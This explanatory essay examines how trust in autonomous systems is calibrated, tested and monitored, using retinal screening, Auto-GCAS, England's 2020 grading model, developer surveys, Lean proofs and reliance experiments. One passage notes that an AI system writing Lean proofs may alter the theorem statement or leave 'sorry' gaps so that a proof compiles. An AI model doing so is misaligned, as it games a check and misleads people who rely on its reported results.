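Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and patients may notice nothing until they begin to lose their sight, so they need regular eye examinations. Many never get them. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting its output. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the system outputs either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to return for screening in a year.

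Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe its validation in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where the clinics' own staff operated the system after brief training. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them without relying on the AI. The centre found more than mild disease in 198 people.

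The system detected 87.2% of the people with this degree of disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. It produced a result for 96.1% of participants. The detection rate was only slightly above its target, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and Abràmoff had founded the company that made the system. But the study's design suits the purpose, because it tested the system in the kind of clinic that would use it, with the kind of staff who would operate it, against a better measurement than any user could make.

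Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates, the system would find 87 of them, miss 13, and refer about 84 healthy people unnecessarily. A specialist will examine the referred patients and correct the unnecessary referrals, but nobody will check the 13 misses until at least the next screening. The system is therefore autonomous mainly when it reports no disease, and its accuracy matters most in those cases.

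The argument for accepting those misses is that patients would often otherwise have no examination at all. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to AI screening during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Regulators have since authorised other autonomous systems for the same task, but clinics have been slow to adopt them. Wu and colleagues (2023) counted about 15,000 insurance claims for this kind of screening up to mid-2023 in the United States, where tens of millions of people have diabetes.

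### Who does the work that users' trust did?

A doctor with well-calibrated trust in a diagnostic program judges whether it is good enough to use, notices if it gets worse, and answers for the decision. When a system acts alone, somebody else has to do all three, mostly through testing, monitoring and liability.

Testing replaces her first judgement and can be much more reliable. No single doctor could have learned from her own patients that the retinal system finds 87% of cases, because she wouldn't know which ones it had missed. But test results apply only to the conditions tested. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for the cities Waymo enters next, or for other companies.

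Monitoring has to catch what changes afterwards, and it needs a lot of data. Suppose a software update doubled Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes. Over a million miles, the expected number of crashes would rise from one or two to two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 20 million miles, it would rise from about 26 to about 51, which would be hard to miss. Waymo now drives that far in a month or two, but a small operator might take years.

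The American monitoring system is not yet adequate for this. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for a company that volunteers its mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents and read the descriptions themselves, and their results, published in July 2026, cover driving through the end of 2024. Reports also depend on the honesty of the companies that file them. Cruise settled with regulators after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

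Liability gives deployers a reason to test and monitor their systems properly. With partial automation, the driver remains responsible for driving safely, even though the system does most of the steering. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, so responsibility moves towards the company. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) argue for the same shift in medicine, where the maker of an autonomous diagnostic system should be liable for harm it causes when a clinic uses it as intended. Liability works best when the harm is easy to trace. A driver hit by a robotaxi knows at once that something went wrong and who owns the car. A patient who loses her sight three years after a clear result may never learn that the system missed her disease, unless someone has kept the photographs of her eyes and looks at them again.

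## Whose trust still matters when a system acts on its own?

When a system makes decisions without a person, four parties can still end its deployment, even if it works exactly as its designers intended. An operator may have an off switch. An organisation can decline to buy the system or cancel it later. A regulator can refuse or withdraw permission. The people the system affects seldom have formal power over it, but they can complain, sue, protest and vote.

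The pilot, the air force, the regulator and the student all judge the system as a whole rather than one answer at a time, but they rely on different evidence. The pilot goes by what she has felt in the cockpit, and the air force looks at accident statistics. The regulator considers test results and how open the company has been, while the student looks at the grade on her certificate.

### A fighter jet that takes over from its pilot

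The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can turn the system off, so it protects only those willing to let a computer take over.

Auto GCAS addresses crashes in which the aircraft is working properly but the pilot loses track of which way is up, fixes her attention on a target, or faints because a hard turn has drained the blood from her brain. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

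The Air Force had first tried warnings, which can't help a pilot who has fainted. Niedober, Ho and colleagues traced the system's history and questioned its engineers for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. They report that nuisance alerts led pilots to turn warning systems off. A Defense Department analysis in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes hadn't changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

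Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for an Air Force magazine, the first rule means the system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. The second requires it to stay in the background while the pilot flies low, drops weapons, dogfights or keeps close formation. Preventing a crash ranks below both.

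It makes sense for a collision avoidance system to put avoiding collisions last among its priorities, because pilots can switch it off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes when it is on, and pilots leave it on for 95% of their flying. It would prevent about 93% of crashes overall. A more cautious version pulls up earlier and would prevent 99.9% when it is on, but it interrupts so many low passes that pilots leave it on for only 70% of their flying. It would prevent about 70% overall. (The 98% was the designers' target, and the other figures are invented.) The gap would be wider if pilots switched the second version off mainly for low flying, where they need it most.

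The engineers therefore had to find out how late an automatic recovery must start so that pilots would not resent it. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

Earlier projects had measured the limit as a height above the ground, but the team measured it in time. Time suits the problem better because a height that is routine in level flight may be fatal in a steep dive. Niedober and colleagues report that, across conditions, pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would clear the ground.

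The team called this interval the nuisance budget. A jet at 600 mph covers about 400 metres in 1.5 seconds, and all the errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted pull-up have to fit within that distance. If allowing for those errors took three seconds, the system would have to start the pull-up either early enough to annoy pilots or late enough to risk hitting the ground.

### Why pilots leave it on

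For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They did not want a computer interfering with a mission, and they became much more accepting once they saw that this one wouldn't.

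It also helped that the pilots had seen the system work repeatedly in tests and recognised its manoeuvre as the wings-level 5-g pull they had learned in training. They could also see a recovery coming, because two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act.

The people interviewed were test pilots, whose job gives them far more evidence about a new system than most users get. Several of the researchers worked for organisations developing or testing the system. The interviews can't show how much each feature contributed, because nobody flew a version without the chevrons or with a strange manoeuvre. But the importance of false alarms fits the earlier history, in which pilots switched off warning systems that bothered them too often.

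The pilots did not object to automation as such. Niedober and colleagues describe a survey that asked pilots and engineers how much automation they would be comfortable with, on a ten-level scale. About 65% of the pilots and 80% of the 15 engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.

Operational pilots have less evidence by which to judge the system. In an online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation. The pilots' trust was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations they flew in. Most had to decide whether to leave the system on without ever having felt it work, so they depended on training, the chevrons and other pilots' stories.

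Too much trust is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who thinks the system will always save her may fly more aggressively or use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this worse, because they show her how much closer to the ground she can go. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early years of service. They judged the pilots' trust generally appropriate but found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew.

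If Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of these crashes, bolder flying would have to put pilots in potentially fatal dives 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. The 98% is an estimate from past accidents, though, and might not hold for pilots who deliberately fly at the system's limits. The system also doesn't protect them from the other dangers of aggressive flying, such as hitting another aircraft.

In one of the rescues, a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. Shapiro describes how the instructor called "Two recover" over the radio while the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. Then the jet rolled upright and climbed. The student's opinion of the system could make no difference during the dive, but he could have died if he had distrusted the system enough to turn it off beforehand.

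Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, the highest count for that aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which also worked on the system, gives a total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Two F-16 pilots who fainted over Nevada in 2020 woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to fly it, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software because the pilots' own actions would have come too late. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center also credits the software with three saves in F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded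 an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The F-22 version uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets rather than a map of the terrain, so it can activate when the aircraft is still some way above the ground.

### What drivers leave on

Drivers can also switch off safety systems in their cars, and there are far more drivers to observe. Mueller summarises a 2025 study of more than 2,000 vehicles that arrived at six carmakers' dealerships in 2023. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of them. Lane departure warning was on in only 57% of the cars that had it without lane departure prevention, which steers or brakes to keep the car in its lane.

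Automatic braking also prevents more rear-end crashes than a warning alone, but most drivers are unlikely to have compared crash statistics. They probably notice how often a feature bothers them. An emergency brake may not act for years, while a lane warning can go off whenever a driver crosses a line on purpose without signalling. This would match what the test pilots said about false alarms.

Other explanations are possible. Many cars switch automatic braking back on each time they start, so leaving it off takes repeated effort. Cars that have only a lane warning may also be older or have cruder sensors. Most vehicles in the study had both lane features, and 87% of those had at least the warning on (76% had both on and 11% only the warning), so drivers don't reject all lane warnings. The type of alert also seems to matter, since a similar 2016 study found that drivers were more likely to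 leave lane systems on if they vibrated than if they beeped.

A low switch-on rate doesn't prove distrust, either. A driver may believe every lane warning is accurate and still turn the system off because she can't stand the noise. Telling her how reliable it is wouldn't change her mind, but a quieter alert might. Whatever the reason, the system can't help people in the 43% of cars where it is off.

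### Buyers and regulators

For most of Auto-GCAS's history, pilots' trust in it hardly mattered, because the Air Force hadn't bought it. Development began in 1984, and the system entered service 30 years later. Some of the delay was technical. Although Shapiro writes that the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, Niedober and colleagues date the first version that covered the full range of flight to 1998. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the work, and the team had to look abroad for a partner and found one in Sweden.

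The Air Force had halted the programme partly because of a faulty analysis of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it counted crashes but not the hours flown, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. He also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in aircraft. The same year, the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. According to the 2005–06 analysis, fighters could meet that goal only with Auto-GCAS.

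Calibrating the buyer's trust required different information from calibrating the pilots' trust. Mapes needed figures on flying hours and costs, while the pilots needed to know that the system would not interfere with their flying. Further testing gave the buyer evidence about reliability. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the Air Force could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 550 pull-ups. But they were not quite typical, because alert pilots had set them up on purpose.

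A regulator also has to judge the company behind a system. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian in a crash. The department objected to the cars' safety and also said that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were.

Regulators can also take the choice away from buyers. Mueller notes that a 2024 US rule requires automatic braking on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029, though the agency responsible wants to extend the deadline to 2031. Under such a rule, a buyer who doubts the technology will get it anyway, but she may still be able to turn it off.

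These roles can overlap. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*, reports that in October 2026 Democratic members of Congress urged the Federal Aviation Administration to pause its rollout around Washington, D.C., of an AI air traffic control tool called SMART. The agency both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, so people who doubted the tool had reason to take their doubts to Congress.

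### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A-levels, which decide most university places. Ofqual, the regulator, had to produce grades without exams. It built a statistical model, much simpler than most of what people now call AI, that set most grades without anyone deciding each case. Students could not opt out. Ofqual both designed the model and regulated exams, so no independent body had to approve it.

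Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the model used only the ranking. It started from the grades that the school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

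Suppose a school had 20 physics students, and the adjusted record implied that 10% would get the top grade, A\*, and 5% would fail. The top two students in the ranking would get an A\* and the bottom one would fail, even if her teacher had expected a C. If the record implied no A\* grades, the best student couldn't get one, however good she was.

The model's statistics did not work with too few students, so it gave teachers' grades some weight in classes of fewer than about 15 and used them alone in classes of about five or fewer. Teachers had generally graded generously, and private schools tend to have smaller classes. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A\* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

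Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers submitted, or about 280,000, and raised about 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Some students lost university places as a result. They protested outside the Department for Education, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party joined the criticism. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave way and awarded each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

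The number of lowered grades doesn't show how many were wrong. About 38% of the teachers' grades were A or A\*, compared with about 25% of grades in 2019, so many of the teachers' grades were too high. The model's figure was about 28%. The government had asked Ofqual to keep standards close to those of earlier years, and the model did this reasonably well. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, it largely kept its contract with the government. But students cared about a different contract, that a grade should reflect their own work, and the model had almost no information about their work beyond their place in the ranking.

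Better trust calibration would not have reconciled the students to the model. A student at a school with poor past results who fully understood how it worked would have known that those results had limited her grade, which would have given her a better argument against the model. Some students surely blamed the model for grades they would have received in an exam anyway, but no explanation could have shown them which grades those were, because there had been no exam.

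A fairer system was closer to the right remedy, although a better formula could have solved only part of the problem. Ofqual could have reduced the advantage of small classes, or refused to fail anyone whose teacher expected a comfortable pass. It still couldn't have identified the student who would have been the first at her school to get an A\* without evidence about her from coursework, a later exam or an appeal. Students had no general right to appeal on the ground that the model had misjudged them. Ministers promised to let students use their mock exam results, but Ofqual suspended the rules for this on 15 August, the day it published them.

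The replacement was more acceptable because it could only raise a grade, so few students had reason to protest. It was not necessarily more accurate, since it restored the teachers' optimism along with their knowledge of individual students. Universities had to find room for many more applicants who now met their offers.

Better calibration might have helped inside the government. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it matched the real A-level grade only about 60% of the time, even though the test used rankings from actual exam marks rather than teachers' estimates. Exam marking is imperfect too, and Ofqual's earlier research had estimated that a student's chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner would give was 96% in maths but only 52% in combined English language and literature. Still, on results day Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the grades "robust" and "dependable".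 If ministers had taken the 60% figure seriously, they would have expected hundreds of thousands of grades to differ from what an exam would have given, and would have had reason to set up a working appeal before results day.

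## Can people make good use of an AI system they do not trust?

People can make good use of an AI system they don't trust if checking its output takes less effort than doing the work themselves. Many writers on AI assume that people adopt only what they trust. In *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) describe trust as a driver of AI use and distrust as a barrier to it. One of their examples is medical imaging, where AI has spread slowly despite its promise. But they also attribute the slow spread to regulation, legal liability and ethical worries, so the example doesn't show how much distrust contributed to it.

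### Trust and the intention to use

The best evidence that trust matters for adoption comes from studies based on the 1989 technology acceptance model. In the original model, people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Later researchers added users' attitude towards the technology and their trust in it. Researchers measure these factors with questionnaires and estimate how strongly each one predicts the others.

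Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, surveyed 312 American students about voice assistants such as Siri. Trust predicted the intention to use them with a total effect of 0.32. If two students found voice assistants equally easy to use, but one trusted them more by one standard deviation, the model would predict that her intention to use them was 0.32 standard deviations higher. The effects of usefulness (0.46) and ease of use (0.63) were larger. A second survey asked 640 American adults about smart technology in general. Trust in its competence had an effect of 0.42 and trust in its integrity and good intentions had an effect of 0.36, both again smaller than the effects of usefulness and ease of use.

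To get a total effect, the researchers multiply the links along each route to intention and add up the routes. For example, usefulness had a direct link of 0.20 to the students' intention. It also had a link of 0.42 to attitude, which had a link of 0.62 to intention. The total effect of usefulness was therefore 0.20 + 0.42 × 0.62, or 0.46. Every route from trust went through usefulness or attitude. If the model is right, two people who like a voice assistant equally and find it equally useful will want to use it equally, even if only one of them trusts it. The students' answers fitted this prediction well, but the adults' fitted it slightly less well, so trust may also have a small direct effect.

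These surveys measured what people said they intended to do, which is a poor guide to adoption here because 96% of the students had already used a voice assistant. The effect may also run the other way, with people coming to trust a voice assistant because they use it and find it useful. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations can't rule this out. Their results apply to consumer products that people are free to ignore and that rarely do much harm.

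### What software developers do

Software developers are a good group for comparing trust with use, because most of them now use AI at work and two large surveys cover both. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is from a research programme at Google, which sells AI coding tools. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in the summer of 2025 and found that 90% used AI at work.

Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, a summary of the survey for Google, describes a "trust paradox". He reports that 65% of respondents rely heavily on AI, but only 24% trust it a lot or a great deal. The paradox mostly disappears when the full answers are set side by side:

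| Answer | Reliance on AI | Trust in its output |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 7% |
| A little | 30% | 23% |
| A moderate amount (reliance) or somewhat (trust) | 37% | 46% |
| A lot | 20% | 20% |
| A great deal | 8% | 4% |

The 65% for reliance includes people who gave the middle answer, but the 24% for trust does not. (The 46% is 100% minus the published figures.) If we count only the top two answers, 28% rely on AI strongly and 24% trust it strongly.

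Even so, some developers use AI without trusting it. If 30% have little or no trust in AI and only 10% don't use it, at least 20% use it with little or no trust. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers who use Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust of its output, so at least 33% did both.

Developers who trust AI more tend to use it more. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. DORA's *Survey Questions* likewise calls reliance, trust and the habit of turning to AI "highly interrelated" and combines them into a single measure of adoption.

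But trust and use have moved in opposite directions over time. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, but trust fell between 2024 and 2025. Existing users may have lost trust, or sceptics may have started using AI. Suppose 62 developers in 100 use AI and 31 of them trust it. If 17 more start using it and only three of those trust it, the share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 43%, even though nobody has changed their mind. In either case, growing trust can't explain the rise in use.

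The 2026 survey asked developers when they trust AI as well as whether they do. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered this question:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
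| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow says that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the figures aren't comparable because the two surveys offered different answers. The 2026 figure adds up the four answers that mention trusting AI. People who chose the most popular answer verify an output before using it, so they take little risk and barely trust AI in the sense of being willing to risk harm. Only 6.6% of respondents trusted AI for important decisions.

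Developers still use AI heavily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. The survey site says 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, though that figure may cover only daily users. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the question about use changed in 2026. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to developers in general.

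Productivity and the fear of being left behind help explain why the developers use a tool they doubt. More than 80% of DORA's respondents said AI had made them more productive, and one said that "no one wants to get left behind". Their complaints are mostly about the work AI leaves them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-written code took longer (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*).

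### When use is compulsory

An employer can also require its staff to use AI. DORA now asks respondents how mandatory they feel AI use is at work. Staff who distrust a tool they have to use can still let that distrust guide how they use it, like the caseworker who has to open a risk-scoring program.

Suppose a company requires its developers to use a coding assistant. One developer distrusts it, so she asks it for code, deletes the result and writes her own. The company gains nothing from her use. Another distrusts the assistant just as much but overrelies on it, submitting its code unread because he thinks the managers who chose it should answer for its mistakes. A third checks all of its code and keeps what works. All three may look the same in the usage records, so to find out whether the requirement is helping, the company has to look at the quality of the work and the time it takes.

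Some evidence suggests that checking is too weak across the software industry, whether or not AI use is compulsory. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study's finding that verification "has not kept pace" with the shift to AI-written code. DORA found that teams with higher AI adoption released more software, but their releases were less stable and more often needed urgent fixes or unplanned rework. This is a survey correlation, so teams with unstable releases may simply turn to AI more often. But it is also consistent with some teams producing code faster than they can check it.

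### When a check pays

A check that catches every error is worth making when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the loss that catching an error avoids, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a piece of code. It has a 5% chance of containing a fault, which would cost her ten hours if she found it only after release. Checking the code takes 15 minutes. On average, the check saves her 5% of ten hours, or 30 minutes, so she should make it.

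The check is worthwhile unless the probability of a fault is below 2.5%. A colleague who thinks the system is wrong 40% of the time should therefore check the code, and so should one who thinks it is wrong 4% of the time, even though their trust in the system differs enormously. If an automated test could do the same job in one minute, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.17%, so the decision would depend even less on how much they trust the system.

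Checking can even make it worthwhile to use a system that is usually wrong. Suppose the developer could write the code herself in two hours. Asking the AI system takes five minutes and checking takes 15. If the code is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own, so the average time in minutes is

20 + 120p

At an error rate of 50%, this comes to 80 minutes, which saves her 40. She saves time as long as the system is wrong less than 83% of the time. She needs only a very rough idea of the error rate to know that trying the system is worthwhile.

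These figures assume that her check is quick and catches every fault, but "almost right" answers can take longer to deal with and their faults are easier to miss. If she spends three hours trying to rescue faulty code instead of throwing it away, the system saves her time only if it is wrong less than 56% of the time. If her check catches only 60% of faults, the saving in the first example falls from 30 minutes to 18, barely more than the time the check takes. About 2% of the code that passes will still be faulty, and she is relying on trust for the faults her check misses. An explanation can help if it makes faults quicker to find, whether or not it increases her trust.

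Developers' use of AI roughly fits this rule. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. A developer can quickly spot a mistake in code she knows, while a mistake in a live system may harm customers before anyone finds it. Some companies may also keep AI out of their live systems, so the pattern may not be purely the developers' choice. Coding agents make the rule harder to follow because they can write far more code than one person has time to read.

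### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the clearest case of people checking an AI system's work instead of trusting it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and what Lean has already checked. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how one company, Axiom, uses Lean. Researchers give Axiom's model a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step.

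With a reliable proof checker, a mathematician can use a very unreliable model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, and the attempts are independent, the model will need 100 attempts on average. The checker will reject the failures, so nobody has to read them. Her opinion of the model affects how long she keeps trying, but not whether she ends up with a false proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean would reject a proof that depended on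 a sign error, which a reader could easily miss in a long manuscript. Readers of the other 400 or so manuscripts have to follow the argument themselves, wait for someone else to do so, or trust the model.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is guaranteed to follow from the formal definitions and assumptions, but any of these may not mean what the reader thinks it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every positive whole number. The statement is then trivially true (4 = 1 + 3, for example), and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though that proof doesn't establish the intended claim about primes.

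Formal statements of problems sometimes contain mistakes. In 2022, OpenAI published a blog post about solving olympiad problems in Lean. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, noticed that a line in one of the problems described the function f where it should have described g, and another participant in the discussion confirmed the error. A model could have given a valid proof of that statement without solving the intended problem. Bailey found the error by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

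The AI system may also change the statement or leave a gap in the proof. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the file will still compile, though with a warning. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using other tools to check that the AI has proved exactly those statements. Similarly, according to Epoch AI, each problem in ProofBench, a test of how well AI models prove theorems, comes with a formal statement that people have already vetted, so the model only has to supply the proof.

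A reader still has to trust the kernel. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) observed that such a certificate moves trust from the model to the kernel. This is an improvement because the kernel is small, changes rarely and does the same job for every proof, so experts can examine it once for everyone. But the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is important or new. The newsletter writer mvidmar points out that Lean verified every step of the ten proofs but couldn't check whether someone else had already published the arguments.

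A proof checker can verify an AI system's proof that a computer program meets its specification, though someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what the program's users need. This method can't show that a patient has pneumonia, because a diagnosis doesn't follow by logic from a chest scan. A doctor who doubts a diagnostic program has no check nearly as easy as running a proof checker.

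## How can one tell whether trust is calibrated?

When a doctor can't easily check a diagnostic program, her hospital has good reason to find out whether she trusts it the right amount. Researchers usually ask people how much they trust a system, or watch what they do with its advice. Both methods provide information only about the person. To judge whether the trust is calibrated, someone also has to know how good the system is, and preferably in which cases it goes wrong.

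### Questionnaires and behaviour

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues used both methods. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Each participant then received a trust score based on how they rated four statements from 1 to 7, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind".

About half the participants also saw which words had influenced the system. On the trust questionnaire, their average score was practically the same as that of participants who saw only the advice (4.40 and 4.45). But when their first answer was wrong and the system was right, those who saw the words switched to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others.

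*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

Trust scores and measures of reliance can disagree because a trust score describes an attitude to the whole system, while each decision to rely on it concerns one case. Schoeffer and colleagues add that time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance. For example, a tired doctor may accept more of a program's answers than she did that morning without trusting it more.

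The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the system's. It can mislead because people often reach the same answer as the system on their own. If a doctor has already diagnosed pneumonia when the program suggests it, we can't infer from her final answer whether she trusts the program. Counting how often she changes her answer after seeing the advice avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether she was right to change it.

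### Two switching rates

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then consider only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

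Suppose two doctors and a program each judge the same 100 scans, answering yes or no. The program is right on 70. Each doctor is right on 60 at first, including 40 that the program gets right and 20 that it gets wrong. Each doctor therefore disagrees with the program on 50 scans, and the program is right on 30 of these. Each doctor then switches to the program's answer on 20 of the 50 scans, and so now agrees with it on 70 of the 100.

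| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the program | 70% | 70% |
| Switches to right advice | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Keeps a right first answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Final accuracy | 64% | 76% |

Doctor A switches on 40% of the disagreements whether the program is right or wrong, so she shows no discernment. Doctor B does better than the program alone. Yet both doctors agree with the program at the same rate, which equals the program's accuracy. This match is not enough to show that their trust is calibrated. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who accepts 70% of the answers from a system that is right 70% of the time could end up with any accuracy from 40% to 100%.

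A total close to 100% is a warning sign, because the two rates add up to 100%, as Doctor A's do, when a person switches at random. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw no explanations switched to the advice 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch rather than able to tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the result differently, taking the fact that people kept a right first answer 72% of the time as evidence that they could recognise wrong advice. The participants' accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Random switching would have produced about the same result, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the system was right exactly half the time.

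Reporting both rates matters because people can improve on one while getting worse on the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised the first rate and lowered the second, while *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the reverse for explanations shown with confidence scores. A combined score can hide such changes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an overall score for appropriate reliance rose by two to four percentage points when people saw explanations, but there was no evidence that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

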